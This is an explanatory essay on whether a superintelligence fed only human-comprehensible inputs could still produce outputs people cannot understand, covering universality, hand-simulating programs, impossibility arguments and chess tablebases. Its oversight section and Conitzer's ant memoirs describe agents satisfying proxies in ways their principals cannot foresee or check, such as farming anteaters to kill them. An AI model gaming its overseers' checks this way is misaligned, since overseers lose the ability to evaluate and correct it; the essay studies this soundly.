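# Whether a superintelligence given only human-comprehensible inputs could still be incomprehensible to humans

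## The argument and what "comprehensible" means

A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of intellectual work. Whether people could understand what such a system produced is an open question in the philosophy of artificial intelligence, and a practical one in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. One reassuring line of thought starts from what the system receives. If it receives nothing but things that people understand, such as the rules of a game or a library of human books, then it seems that nothing it gives back can lie beyond them. Set out in full, this argument from comprehensible inputs has three premises and a conclusion:

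1. People can understand every input that the system receives.
2. Each operation that the system performs on those inputs is simple enough for people to understand.
3. A chain of understandable steps that starts from understandable inputs ends in something understandable.
4. So people can understand everything that the system produces.

The second premise is appealing because of how computers work. A processor adds, compares and copies numbers, and a schoolchild with a pencil can do any one of those operations.

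The numbered argument is a reconstruction, since no author seems to have stated all of it. The closest version is *why do people think humans are stupid*, a post on the forum LessWrong by the pseudonymous DragonGod, who doubts that anything could be as far above humans as humans are above ants. DragonGod argues that some ideas are too big for a person's working memory (the few items anyone can keep in mind at once), but that pen and paper or a laptop can make up for this, so if no human could ever grasp a concept, probably no agent could either. This argument relies on universality rather than on inputs. Universality is the property of a computer that can, given enough time and memory, carry out any computation another computer can.

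### Reading, checking, following and grasping

The word "understand" is ambiguous, which makes it hard to build an argument on. In *Relational Understanding and Instrumental Understanding*, Richard Skemp (1976) argues that people use it both for having a rule that works and for knowing what to do and why, and that this causes trouble in mathematics classrooms. He imagines a pupil who has missed a lesson and whose teacher tells him that the area of a rectangle is its length times its breadth. The pupil says he sees, and he gets all his answers right. If someone tells him that he doesn't really understand, he will point to those answers as evidence that he does.

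For machines, the division has to be finer. *Reading* an output means knowing what claim or recommendation it contains. *Checking* an output means establishing that it is correct, which can be done with a machine or a test and doesn't require knowing why it is correct. *Following* a derivation means going through each step from inputs to output and seeing that it is valid. *Grasping* a conclusion means knowing why it holds, well enough to explain it and to predict what would happen in a similar case.

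The four meanings of "comprehensible" differ even for a line of school arithmetic such as 4.8 × 0.6 = 2.88. A child who knows the notation can read the line without knowing whether it is true. With a calculator, she can check it without seeing any of the steps. Her teacher then tells her the usual rule, which is to ignore the decimal points, multiply 48 by 6 to get 288, count the digits after the points in the question (there are two), and put the point back so that the answer has two as well. Now she can follow the calculation, but she may still not know why the rule works.

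Skemp tutored a boy in this position. The boy applied the rule for multiplying decimals to division and got 0.08 for 4.8 ÷ 0.6, when the right answer is 8. Skemp did not think him stupid, because the boy was sensibly extending what he knew. But a child who understood the rule would have known where it stops applying. Each digit after a decimal point stands for a division by ten, so 4.8 × 0.6 is 48/10 × 6/10 = 288/100, and the tens multiply. When one number divides the other, the tens cancel, which leaves 48/6. One could perhaps argue about how much the boy had *followed*, if seeing that a step is valid requires a reason for it. He could see that each step obeyed the rule, and formal logic requires no more than that.

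Roman Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, describes the same gap on a larger scale. Programmers can in principle convert any AI system into an enormous decision tree made only of "if" statements. Yampolskiy argues that this makes the system human-readable but not human-understandable. A patient person could follow any branch of the tree from top to bottom without understanding why it ends where it does.

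The argument's conclusion changes depending on which of these senses it uses. If "understand" means reading, the conclusion is modest and mostly safe for output in English or standard notation, though less so for output in a code that nobody has learned. If it means checking, the inputs hardly matter, because people can check an output only if a test for it exists. Anyone with a calculator can confirm that two large numbers multiply to a third, however the machine found them, but a fifty-year plan for a country's farming has no comparable test until many of those years have passed.

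The argument is strongest when "understand" means following each step. If every step is valid, the last line follows from the first, but someone who follows every step may still not grasp the whole. In *Science and Hypothesis*, the mathematician Henri Poincaré asked why mathematics, if its theorems all follow by formal logic, does not collapse into "a gigantic tautology" (the claim that an output cannot contain more information than its input raises much the same puzzle). He observed that a reader of a purely logical proof can immediately see how each proposition leads to the next without readily seeing how the first led to the last. Anna Sierpinska, who writes on mathematics education, asks whether understanding a proof consists in examining each of its syllogisms in turn and being convinced that it obeys the rules. Anyone who answers no has to split premise 3 into two premises, one about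 following and one about grasping, and the second needs a separate argument.

DragonGod's post conflates following with grasping. DragonGod claims that a motivated person with enough time and resources can *grasp* anything, and supports this with the claim that a person can learn to *compute* anything computable. But computing is following, which the boy with the decimals could do. The post needs a reason to think that enough following, with good enough aids, turns into grasping. Perhaps it often does, since plenty of students work through a proof several times and then see the point of it.

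Premise 3 also resembles the bad inference that a walk must be short because each step is short. If each step takes a person at most *c* units of effort, *n* steps take up to *n* × *c*, and the premises put no limit on *n*. Mistakes also accumulate. Someone who makes a mistake at random once in a thousand steps has about a one in 22,000 chance of completing ten thousand steps without one. Some properties of the steps do carry over to the whole, however. An argument is valid if every step in it is valid, even though the effort of following it grows with each step. Much of the disagreement about superintelligence is over whether grasping an argument is more like validity or effort in this respect.

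### In principle and in practice, alone and with help

Given unlimited time, paper and patience, a person could follow any finite chain of simple steps. This is a claim about what is possible in principle, and people who make it are often addressing a different question from people concerned with the near future. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that saying science will never understand intelligence may sound humble, but sounds arrogant when the claim includes scientists a million years from now. The point is fair, but it doesn't help someone who has to approve or reject a machine's proposal within days.

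A commenter under DragonGod's post grants that it is legitimate to ask whether an AI could think a thought that no human could understand in a billion years, but says the question has little bearing on the risks of AI or on any other practical purpose. Another commenter gives the example of a medieval lord who meets someone making gunpowder and has no idea what is going on. The process is incomprehensible to him in practice, but in principle a few lessons and a demonstration would teach him roughly what the powder does and how to make it.

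Who "people" are matters just as much. A research community with computers, a library and a century can follow far more than one person with a pencil. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls the hopeful view the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. (Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting large numbers of internal values.) The paper grants that humans have limited memory, processing power, speed and attention. Strong Explanatory Optimism holds that people could still understand generally intelligent machines, given enough time and the help of concise explanations, memory devices and other cognitive tools. Weaker versions claim only that people could understand most of what a neural network does.

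So it is consistent to be optimistic about what people can comprehend with tools while being pessimistic about what they can comprehend unaided. However, when a computer carries out nearly all the steps and reports that they are valid, the community has checked the result, but possibly none of its members has followed the derivation or grasped the conclusion. A tool that shortens or reorganises the derivation for a human reader helps in a different way from one that goes through the derivation in the reader's place.

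### Where the argument can break

The simplest way the argument can fail is that the chain of reasoning is too long for anyone to get through, even though every step is simple and visible. People then can't follow the reasoning, which usually means they can't grasp it either, although they may still be able to check the result with a test or a machine. Better tools would help, and so would a shorter route to the same conclusion, if there is one.

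A system might also form concepts that people lack. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* describes this with two sets, C_M for the concepts a machine uses and C_H for the concepts humans have. The machine and humans can communicate using the overlap, C_M ∩ C_H. The remainder, C_M \ C_H, contains the concepts that the machine uses and humans do not understand. The paper defines "alien concepts" more narrowly, as those that make a causal difference to the machine's computation and that humans are fundamentally unable to comprehend. This excludes concepts that people haven't met yet but could be taught. Premise 2 rules out neither kind. A person can understand every multiplication inside a neural network without having a word for, or even a rough idea of, the pattern that the multiplications pick out.

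Yampolskiy thinks that some alien concepts in the narrow sense are likely to exist. He argues that more demanding courses need more able students, so understanding an algorithm might need more ability than the cleverest human has. But courses have time limits, so students' failures are evidence about what people can learn in a limited time. DragonGod would say that an idea that seems beyond everyone is only too large for working memory, in which case the missing concept is a long chain of steps that people could follow by writing more of it down. Another commenter on the post replies that some people never learn decimals however much they study, and that it is hard to say where in the range of human ability the supposed power to learn anything begins. That objection somewhat weakens the case for a sharp line between minds that can learn anything and minds that cannot, but it doesn't establish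 that any particular idea is beyond everyone.

The system might instead have evidence that people lack. Someone who hasn't seen a colleague's measurements may follow the reasoning based on them but be unable to check the measurements themselves. Premise 1 excludes this as long as people know everything that goes into the system, but not once the system makes an observation that its human overseers do not share. The remedy, where possible, is to give people the evidence.

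### What overseers need

People who oversee an AI system have to decide whether to let its proposals go ahead. Reading a proposal tells them what they would be approving, but they must at least be able to check it too, or their approval adds nothing to the system's own recommendation. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, quotes the computer scientist Bill Hibbard's warning that if the thoughts of AI systems are incomprehensible, people will be unable to sort out the effects of conflicts between the systems' interests and their own. Grasping a proposal is often less necessary than checking it. Skemp concedes that a rule without reasons is the quicker way to a page of right answers. But such a rule can fail in unfamiliar cases, as it did when the boy turned to division, and a superintelligence's proposals might well be unfamiliar.

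In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer considers a problem that arises earlier, when people tell a superintelligent AI what they want. He worries that the AI would probably have options that no human could have imagined and that human concepts would describe poorly. He sets aside whether it would obey its instructions or take them too literally. Nobody can give a direct example of such an option, because any option a human author describes is one that a human has thought of. Conitzer therefore supposes that ants had somehow aligned humans with themselves, so that the humans do what the ants would want by the ants' own concepts. He then presents a series of short memoirs written as if by these humans.

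In the opening memoir, the humans build bridges for the colonies and kill anteaters, but never study the world. When a disease kills large numbers of ants, the humans carry on with their tasks. In another memoir, the humans get their satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they farm anteaters and release them beside the colonies to spear them. The ants could not have foreseen this, and nobody could explain it to them afterwards. Tighter rules also limit how much the humans can help. Humans who may only give information can tell the ants where food is but cannot explain infectious disease to them. Humans who may act only in ways that ants recognise can steer an infected ant away from the colony but cannot use an antifungal.

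In the last memoir, those limits are gone, and a council works out what the ants would want if they could comprehend what humans comprehend. The council decides that some ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light. Conitzer doubts that the council's question has a meaning, since ants who understood it would have to be different from what they are. In *Contemporary Debates in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which includes the chapter, Nyholm, Kasirzadeh and Zerilli describe the difficulty as a "deep epistemic mismatch", a large difference in what the two parties can know.

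Conitzer's ants never grasp what the humans are doing, but they may have some means of checking the results. A colony that could compare deaths before and after an antifungal would have some evidence that the treatment worked, even without the concept of a fungus. The anteater farm shows how badly such a test can mislead, because the ants would notice a human killing an anteater at their door, which would look to them like very good service. The memoirs also have little bearing on the argument from comprehensible inputs, because in most of them the humans study the world for themselves. In those cases the ants are short of evidence as well as concepts, and Conitzer never limits the humans to information that the ants could understand.

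Conitzer considers the reply that a superintelligence may not be able to understand much more than people can. Perhaps it would understand every topic at a level that a talented person could just about reach in one, after a lifetime of study and with help from AI. People could then still usefully weigh in on its decisions. Even allowing for growing knowledge, better tools and conversation with the AI, though not for changes to the human brain, he does not see how anyone could be confident that nothing important lies beyond what humans can learn. His evidence is quantum physics, where he thinks a century of work has brought little progress towards a good intuitive understanding. This example concerns only intuitive understanding. Physicists can still read the equations of quantum theory, follow the derivations and check the predictions in a laboratory, whereas the ants could do nothing similar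 with the antifungal.

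## Working a superintelligence's program by hand

Suppose someone has a superintelligence's complete program and all its inputs written out on paper. With a pencil and unlimited time and blank paper, she carries out the program one operation at a time until it yields an answer. It is hard to think of a case more favorable to the argument from comprehensible inputs, because she sees every input and performs every operation herself. If she still doesn't understand the answer, then the third premise, that understandable steps from understandable inputs end in something understandable, must be false.

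### Universality

In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine with a paper tape, a finite set of symbols and a finite table of rules. At each step the machine reads one square of the tape, and a rule determines what it writes there, which way it moves and which rule applies next. Three rules are enough to add one to a binary number. The machine starts at the right-hand digit. If the square holds 1, it writes 0 and moves one square to the left. If the square holds 0, it writes 1 and stops. If the square is blank, it also writes 1 and stops. Given 1011 (eleven), the machine changes the last two digits to 0 and the digit before them to 1, then stops with 1100 (twelve) on the tape.

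Turing showed that a single machine of this kind can simulate any other. Its tape holds a coded copy of the other machine's rules and input, and its own rules are instructions for carrying out the coded ones. Ordinary computers are also universal in this sense, given enough memory. The Church–Turing thesis claims that a Turing machine can carry out anything people would intuitively call a computation. Nobody can prove the thesis, since the intuitive idea has no exact definition, but most mathematicians and computer scientists accept it.

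In Turing's day a "computer" was usually a person whose job was to do calculations, and Turing built his model of computation from steps that such a person could do with a pencil. In *Deutsch Files II*, a conversation with Brett Hall, the physicist David Deutsch remarks that Turing imagined a machine made of paper because he wanted to model computation, not to understand paper. The clerk working through a superintelligence's program is therefore close to what Turing was modelling, and she could in principle carry out any program.

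Simpler machines lack this ability. A finite automaton has a fixed number of internal states and no tape to write on. It cannot check whether the brackets match in every formula, because it would have to track how many brackets are still open, and some formulas have more open brackets than the automaton has states. A Turing machine can keep the count on its tape.

### The ceiling, the notebook and the universal explainer

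In *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues against the idea that future AI would be no more comprehensible to people than people are to dogs. He says that although Turing machines far surpass finite automata, it is known that no further kind of machine surpasses Turing machines by as much. Past a certain threshold, every machine can simulate every other, and they differ only in speed. He grants that a human who thought ten thousand times faster than everyone else would be impressive, but argues that the others could still understand history "by playing it in extreme slow motion".

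The science-fiction writer Greg Egan expressed a similar view to the philosopher Russell Blackford in *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009). Egan believes that humans have crossed a threshold that puts them, in a certain sense, on an equal footing with any being that has mastered abstract reasoning. His Amiga 500 from 1988 could do anything his 2008 iMac could, except respond to outside events in real time, if he had the patience to swap floppy disks all day. He suspects that "something broadly similar applies to minds", and that people could understand whatever aliens with a billion-year history had to say, "given enough patience, and a very large notebook".

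Deutsch makes the boldest claim of the three, that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be understood. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he rejects the astrophysicist Martin Rees's speculation that parts of reality might be beyond human brains as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. If brains lack speed or memory, computers can make up for it, as pencil and paper have long done. He thinks that saying they lack something else amounts to saying that part of the world has no explanation, which he compares to an appeal to the supernatural. On his view, an AI with the same ability would be another universal explainer and not a higher sort of being.

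The second half of Deutsch's argument seems to assume its conclusion. A fact that only nonhuman minds could explain would still have an explanation, so one can believe in such facts without believing that the world is inexplicable. The first half, about speed and memory, is much harder to dismiss, and Aaronson and Egan also rely on it.

### How long the work would take

A graphics processor can do a trillion operations in well under a second. At one operation a second, without sleep, the clerk would need about 31,700 years (10¹² seconds divided by some 31.6 million seconds in a year). She would complete about 2.5 billion operations in a working life of eighty years, so the job would take nearly four hundred such lives. If each operation took one line and each sheet held fifty lines, the working would fill twenty billion sheets, a stack about two thousand kilometres high.

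Aaronson's slow motion has the same difficulty. At his ratio of ten thousand to one, ordinary people would need nearly fourteen months to go through an hour of the fast thinker's work, and ten thousand years to go through a year of it. The exception Egan made for his Amiga also matters more to an overseer than to a hobbyist with an old computer, because a proposal about an epidemic or a power grid responds to outside events, and approving it many centuries later would be useless.

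A million clerks could finish the trillion operations in under twelve days if none had to wait for another's result, though in most programs many would. Each clerk would also see only a millionth of the work. Deutsch suggests handing the job to a computer, which would be faster still, but then nobody would have gone through any of it.

Even a clerk who spent 31,700 years working through the program by hand would learn only that it produces this answer from these inputs. She wouldn't know whether the answer is right, because she would have reproduced any mistake in the program.

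### Carrying out steps without understanding them

Someone working a program by hand may also not know what its symbols mean. If the adding machine's three rules were written with X for 1 and O for 0, a person who had never heard of binary numbers could follow them and turn XOXX into XXOO without error, with no idea that she had added one to eleven.

One participant in an online discussion of Egan's remarks argues that, with infinite time and paper, a sufficiently well-trained dog could carry out the operations of a universal machine, and a chimpanzee could simulate a human brain. The chimpanzee might then produce a proof in linear algebra, line by line, but the gap between its own abilities and a human's would be as large as before. The participant adds that some people could learn to carry out the steps of a universal machine, yet nobody manages to teach them linear algebra.

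No dog has been trained this way, but the reply also works with a pocket calculator. Its processor carries out every step of every sum, and hardly anyone would say that it understands arithmetic. So being able to execute a program is not sufficient for understanding what the program does.

Nor is it necessary. The Ackermann function is a rule for getting one whole number from two others:

- A(0, n) = n + 1
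- A(m, 0) = A(m − 1, 1)
- A(m, n) = A(m − 1, A(m, n − 1))

With m = 1 the function adds 2 to n. With m = 2 it gives 2n + 3, with m = 3 it gives 2ⁿ⁺³ − 3, and with m = 4 it gives a tower of powers of 2, minus 3. Each row repeats the operation of the row before. A(4, 2) has 19,729 digits, and A(5, 5) is too large for anyone to write out or compute by following the rule. Yet a mathematician who has seen how each row builds on the last can explain why the values grow so fast and what the next row will look like, while a clerk who only applied the three lines could work for the rest of her life without finding that out.

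Egan's defenders can fairly say that he never claimed otherwise. His threshold is for beings that have mastered abstract reasoning, which excludes dogs and processors. A reader commenting under the interview objects that, by Egan's argument, earthworms should be able to understand people, since they have neurons too. This objection fails for the same reason. Egan is talking about general-purpose tools of thought, not what brains are made of. But if his claim is about minds that can reason abstractly, the theorem that universal computers can simulate one another doesn't prove it. The claim that every such mind can understand whatever any other understands is a conjecture modelled on that theorem, and Egan's "I suspect" is about the right degree of confidence for it.

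Unlike the dog, the clerk can also experiment. If she runs the adding machine on OOOX, she gets OOXO. Running it on each new result gives OOXX, then OXOO, and before long she may guess that it counts. Running a program gives evidence of what it does to anyone who can form hypotheses. This takes minutes with three rules, but each experiment with a superintelligence's program could take another 31,700 years, and the pattern might be far too intricate for anyone to guess from a few results.

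### Who understands, the person or the person with the paper

A universal machine in Turing's sense has an unlimited tape. No person has an unlimited memory or an unlimited life, so strictly speaking no person is a universal machine, and neither is any computer or superintelligence. The notebook is meant to supply the missing memory, but the clerk has to read it through her own working memory, which holds about seven items. Another commenter under the interview, Harald Striepe, suggests that the comparison with computers fails here. He argues that consciously understanding complex relationships requires a person to model many things at once, which is different from working through a single stream of tasks.

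People can partly get around the limit of seven because it applies to units, and units can grow with practice and good notation. Someone who reads English takes in whole words rather than separate letters, and an engineer can write one symbol for a table of a thousand numbers and then reason about the symbol. This helps only as far as the material has some structure to exploit. A table of a thousand unrelated numbers can be given a short name too, but knowing the name doesn't let anyone say what is in the table.

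If working through the program by hand produces understanding, that understanding may not be the clerk's. In a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers questions in Chinese by following a book of instructions. Some philosophers reply that the whole system of man, book and scraps of paper understands Chinese. If the same is true of the clerk and her two thousand kilometres of paper, the system they form understands the superintelligence's answer, but she does not, and she is the one who has to decide whether to act on it.

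Deutsch quotes Einstein's remark, "My pencil and I are more clever than I", but Einstein seems to have used his pencil differently from the clerk. He wrote things down to free his attention and catch his mistakes, and the important results went back into his head, where he could reason further with them. A simple way to tell the two situations apart is to ask how the superintelligence's answer would change if one of its inputs were slightly different. Someone who has grasped the answer can often say, while the clerk has to work through the program again from the first line.

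Many small children could learn to manipulate the symbols of Boolean logic (the algebra of "and", "or" and "not") if somebody made a game of it. They would not know what the game was for, and they could not work out a forgotten rule from the others. Most can learn the reasons once they grow up. This supports Egan's view, since it shows mere execution turning into understanding, but it takes years, during which the child's brain changes as well as her notebook.

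### Whether there is another step up

Defenders of universality can reply that tools have repeatedly helped people exceed what looked like fixed limits. Nobody could have kept the whole proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in mind without writing. Once someone can reliably get from one line to the next, she can use paper to extend her memory and, in effect, her attention span, and there is no obvious point at which this stops working. Being able to follow each step is a prerequisite, which may explain why no amount of paper would help a chimpanzee.

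On this view, the step from chimpanzee to human happens only once, because there is nothing further of the same kind to gain. Numeral systems have a similar limit. Roman numerals need new letters, or very long rows of the old ones, as numbers grow. Ten digits with place value can represent every whole number, so a better system could only be shorter or easier to use.

The comparison also shows a weakness in the view that humans are universal explainers. Whole-number digits can't express one half or the square root of two, so mathematicians had to invent further notation. A system is universal only for a particular domain. The Church–Turing thesis specifies that domain for computation, but there is no agreed list of what a universal explainer has to cover. It is therefore hard to know whether human understanding covers all of it or only a part, as whole-number digits cover only some numbers.

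Critics add that it would be a remarkable coincidence if the kind of intelligence that let a primate start farming were also the highest kind. Human ancestors built no cities for millions of years, and their descendants built them almost as soon, by evolutionary standards, as they were able to, which suggests that humans are only just intelligent enough for civilisation. I doubt that this settles anything.

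 The first species to cross any threshold will find itself only just above it, whether or not there is another threshold higher up.

The physicist David Wolpert criticizes the appeal to tools in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (2022). He agrees that writing, computers and culture, which he calls cognitive prostheses, have enormously enlarged what people can do, and he describes a feedback loop in which better tools lead to better technology and so to better tools. But it isn't clear to him that the loop has ever produced a wholly new cognitive ability rather than extending the ones people started with. A defender of universality would answer that no wholly new ability is needed, so the two sides disagree about the same point that the numerals left open.

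### What the impossibility results prove

Yampolskiy's *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* offers several arguments meant to prove that people could not understand a superintelligence. One uses Aaronson's comparison to reach the opposite conclusion. Finite automata cannot recognise some patterns that stronger machines can, and Yampolskiy thinks people will fail in the same way with some of a superintelligence's explanations. To people, who can hold seven items in short-term memory, a machine that could hold a trillion would seem to have infinite short-term memory. He then says that people are not in the same class of automata as the machine "even if theoretically, given infinite time, they are", which concedes everything Aaronson claimed. That leaves his prediction that people will fail in practice, and the clerk's 31,700 years already support it well without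 any theory of automata.

Another argument is based on treating explanation as compression, since a useful explanation has to be shorter than a complete copy of the system that made the decision. There are 2ᴺ strings of N binary digits but only 2ᴺ − 1 shorter strings, so no method can shorten every string without losing information. Yampolskiy's example is a neural network that weighs a hundred facts about a mortgage applicant. If it reports all hundred with their weights, the applicant learns nothing useful, and if it reports only the top two, the explanation is inaccurate because the other ninety-eight also counted. The math is correct, but it proves only that some strings can't be shortened, not that a superintelligence's decisions are among them. The argument also requires explanations to be completely accurate, and few good explanations are, since people can know why a kettle boils without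 an account of each molecule.

Yampolskiy also argues that a human mind has a finite number of possible states, that some minds have more, and that a human therefore cannot fully understand those minds. This would follow if understanding a thing required a separate mental state for each of its states. But someone who understands how a mechanical counter with four dials works would still understand it if it had enough dials to have more possible states than a brain. His appeal to Gödel's first incompleteness theorem is no stronger. The theorem shows that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic leaves some truths unproved, and Yampolskiy treats decisions as mathematical conjectures and explanations as their proofs. He admits that this translation need not preserve meaning. A machine that reasons within such a system can't prove those truths either, so the theorem gives no reason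 to think that the machine understands something that people don't.

Arthur Charlesworth's result is a proper theorem, though about something narrower. Charlesworth (2019), in *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition*, asks whether human thinking could ever fully comprehend itself. Gödel had suggested a limit of this sort in 1951, but his argument required human reasoners to be perfectly consistent. In standard logic a single contradiction lets one prove anything, even that 0 = 1, and real people contradict themselves. Charlesworth's theorem allows them to. It treats an agent simply as a function from coded inputs to coded outputs, counts only the first output for each input, and permits no outside help. For every such agent, at least one of these statements is true:

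1. No Turing machine can accurately simulate the agent's outputs.
2. There is a particular program for which the agent, when asked whether it halts (eventually stops) or runs forever, cannot give the true answer.

The reason is easiest to see if a simulation of the agent exists. One can then build a program that uses the simulation to find out what the agent will say about that same program. The program runs forever if the agent says it halts, and halts if the agent says it runs forever. If the agent never answers, it hasn't given the true answer either. A person asked to reply yes or no to "Will you answer no?" is in much the same position. She can't answer correctly, but a bystander who knows her well can predict her reply.

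Charlesworth connects this to comprehension using a criterion from the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who held that people don't really understand something until they have taught it to a computer. If no program can simulate human thinking, then by this standard nobody can fully understand it. If one can, humans have a blind spot about that program. The theorem also applies to groups, so no finite group of people could fully master an AI system that accurately simulated the group, even if the group included a computer to do the tedious parts.

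Knuth's criterion is demanding. Nobody can write a program that reproduces the clicks of a particular Geiger counter, yet physicists understand Geiger counters well. The blind spot is also very small. It concerns one specially built question about the agent itself, which another agent might answer correctly. Charlesworth notes that the agent may even accept the same true statement when it is presented alone rather than as one of a pair. He remarks that it might not be surprising if a group could not understand an AI superior to it, but the theorem doesn't establish this. A superintelligence that ran on a computer would also have a blind spot.

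### Concepts that people might be unable to form

The philosopher Colin McGinn describes a different kind of limit. He calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that property or theory. He thinks humans may be cognitively closed to the solution of the mind–body problem (how a brain gives rise to conscious experience), and perhaps to the nature of free will and meaning. In his view, the solution to the mind–body problem is an ordinary fact about nature, and a mind with a different structure might find it easy to understand.

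Cognitive closure is compatible with everything Turing proved. The clerk might carry out a program that ended by printing McGinn's missing theory, and understand it no better than the other clerk understood XXOO. But McGinn has no uncontested example of a problem closed to humans. People have failed to solve the mind–body problem for centuries, which is what one would expect whether it is closed to them or just very hard.

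The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that the comparison with animals fails. A monkey isn't baffled by questions about electrons, because it doesn't understand the questions, let alone the answers. People can ask how brains produce experience, and their language lets them build an unlimited number of sentences from a limited vocabulary, so they should be able to parse the answer. This argument is fairly persuasive about parsing an answer, but less so about understanding it. A four-year-old can ask why the sky is blue and parse much of the reply without understanding the explanation.

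Wolpert has another objection to the language argument. Dennett and the linguist Noam Chomsky marvel at how many sentences people can form, but Wolpert is struck by how restricted those sentences are. Every sentence, and every proof in human mathematics, is a finite string of symbols from a finite alphabet. He finds it suspicious that this form, which ordinary speech developed for casual conversation, should be able to express all of physical reality. An ant that could describe the world only in pheromone trails might likewise think that they could express everything. He wonders what mathematics would be like with infinitely long proofs, or with proofs that extend in several dimensions instead of along a line.

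He also makes a statistical argument, which he admits is crude. Every one of the billions of other species that have lived on Earth has been unable to understand some part of reality, so humans probably are too. He mentions Laplace's rule of succession, which gives a chance of 1 in *n* + 2 that the next case will break a pattern that has held *n* times, or about one in a billion after a billion species. But no other species has built a telescope either, so the same calculation would make it almost certain that humans never have. The calculation treats humans as a typical next case, which is a poor assumption when the question is about an ability in which they are already known to be unusual.

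Wolpert's appeal to computer science is more relevant to Aaronson's ceiling. Theorists study machines with an "oracle", a device that instantly and correctly answers questions no Turing machine can settle, such as which programs halt. A machine with an oracle can solve problems that no ordinary machine could solve in any amount of time, a machine with a stronger oracle can solve still more, and there is no strongest oracle. The ceiling therefore holds only for step-by-step machines without an oracle. But nobody knows how to build an oracle, and a superintelligence whose program fits on paper doesn't have one. Its program and its answers are finite strings of symbols, as human mathematics is, so if such strings leave out most of reality, the machine's strings do too.

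Wolpert's comparison with the paramecium, a single-celled organism, is harder to answer. A paramecium lacks even the notion of a question, and Wolpert asks whether there are equally basic constructs that humans will never be able to imagine. A finite brain is enough to hold the notion of a question, so a finite program might be enough to hold one of these constructs. The clerk could then carry out every operation that used it, and those operations would look like the rest of the arithmetic in her notebooks.

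## Chess: simple rules and moves nobody can explain

Most children can learn the rules of chess in an afternoon. A program given only those rules meets the first premise of the argument from comprehensible inputs about as well as any real system can. Such programs exist, unlike the clerk's superintelligence, and some of their moves baffle the world's best players.

### Perfect play, worked out backward

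An endgame tablebase is a complete table of perfect play for every chess position with few pieces, computed from the rules alone. It contains no strategy. For each position it lists the result (win, loss or draw) and a distance, such as the number of moves to checkmate. A computer builds it by starting where games end:

1. List every legal arrangement of the chosen pieces, once with White to move and once with Black to move.
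2. Mark every checkmate as lost for the player to move.
3. Mark a position as won if the player to move can reach a position that is lost for the opponent.
4. Mark a position as lost if every legal move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, moving further from checkmate each time, until no new position gets a mark. All the remaining positions are draws.

Suppose White has a king on c6 and a queen on g7, and Black has only a king, on c8. Black can move only to b8 or d8, and White's queen then gives checkmate on b7 or d7. The program marks the position as lost for Black, and it marks any position from which White can reach it as a win in two moves. If a move captures a piece, the program looks up the resulting position in the table for fewer pieces.

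No step in this procedure is harder than looking at a diagram and listing the legal moves, so the second premise holds too. But there are 423,836,835,667,331 positions with seven pieces, counting the kings, according to revoof's *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, an announcement on the chess site Lichess. Bojun Guo generated the tables in five months on two machines, one of which could run 384 streams of calculation at once. The tables take up 18.4 terabytes, or about a third of a bit per position. A person looking at one position a second would need more than 13 million years to see them all.

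Some wins are very long. ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022) recounts that two knights can need 115 moves to beat a single pawn, and that the record with six pieces on the board is 262 moves. With seven pieces it is 549. The physicist Marc Bourzutschky, who has computed many of these tables, points out that the seven-piece figure is slightly inflated, because White promotes a pawn to a knight after six moves and the real difficulty starts there. He prefers to count moves up to the next capture or promotion, which makes the seven-piece record 517. The longest eight-piece win he found among endings without pawns took 584 moves, though many people had expected one of over a thousand.

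Tim Krabbé, a Dutch chess writer, played through some of the long six-piece wins and found the experience eerie. "It's like being revealed the Meaning of Life, but it's in Estonian," he wrote. He thought a grandmaster understands such moves no better than someone who learned the game the day before.

Krabbé could read every move and had no reason to doubt that they were correct, since a second program can check a table by confirming that each entry agrees with the entries one move away. But he had no idea why the moves worked. In one ending with a rook and pawn against a bishop and pawn, White can force mate in 72 moves by putting the king on h7, while every other move only draws. The shortest explanation a teacher can give for the king move is a huge tree of variations.

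In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, the psychologist Thomas Griffiths suggests a reason for this strangeness. People break a problem into subgoals because they can't compute very much at once, and a player with enough computing power doesn't need to. Human players try to trap a piece or drive the king to the edge of the board. A tablebase only reduces the distance to a win, so there may be no plan behind its moves for a spectator to find.

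### Nothing comes out that was not put in

A defender of the argument from comprehensible inputs could say that the table must already be in the rules, since the program worked from nothing else. Information theory has two precise versions of this idea.

Claude Shannon measured information by uncertainty. The entropy of an unknown quantity X is

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ 1/p(x),

where p(x) is the probability of each possible value. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. The mutual information I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y) is the amount of uncertainty about X that disappears when someone learns Y. The *data processing inequality* applies when a program computes Z from Y alone, with no other access to X:

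I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y).

Processing can lose information about the outside world but can't add any. If someone tosses a coin in a locked room, for example, the rules of chess give no information about how it landed, and neither does anything a computer can derive from them.

Andrei Kolmogorov's measure applies to a single object and doesn't need probabilities. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string of digits x is the length of the shortest program p that makes a fixed universal computer U print x and stop:

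K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }.

A million zeros have low complexity, because a very short program can print them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity, because there is usually no better way to print them than to list them. If a program f turns x into f(x), then

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c,

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on x or f. The output can be only slightly more complex than the input and the program together.

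Both results hold for the tablebase. Even at a generous one megabyte, the rules and the program that builds the table would be about one eighteen-millionth the size of the 18.4 terabytes they describe. Picking out one of 424 trillion positions takes about 49 bits, so the program, those 49 bits and a rule for choosing between equally good moves specify all 549 moves of the longest win.

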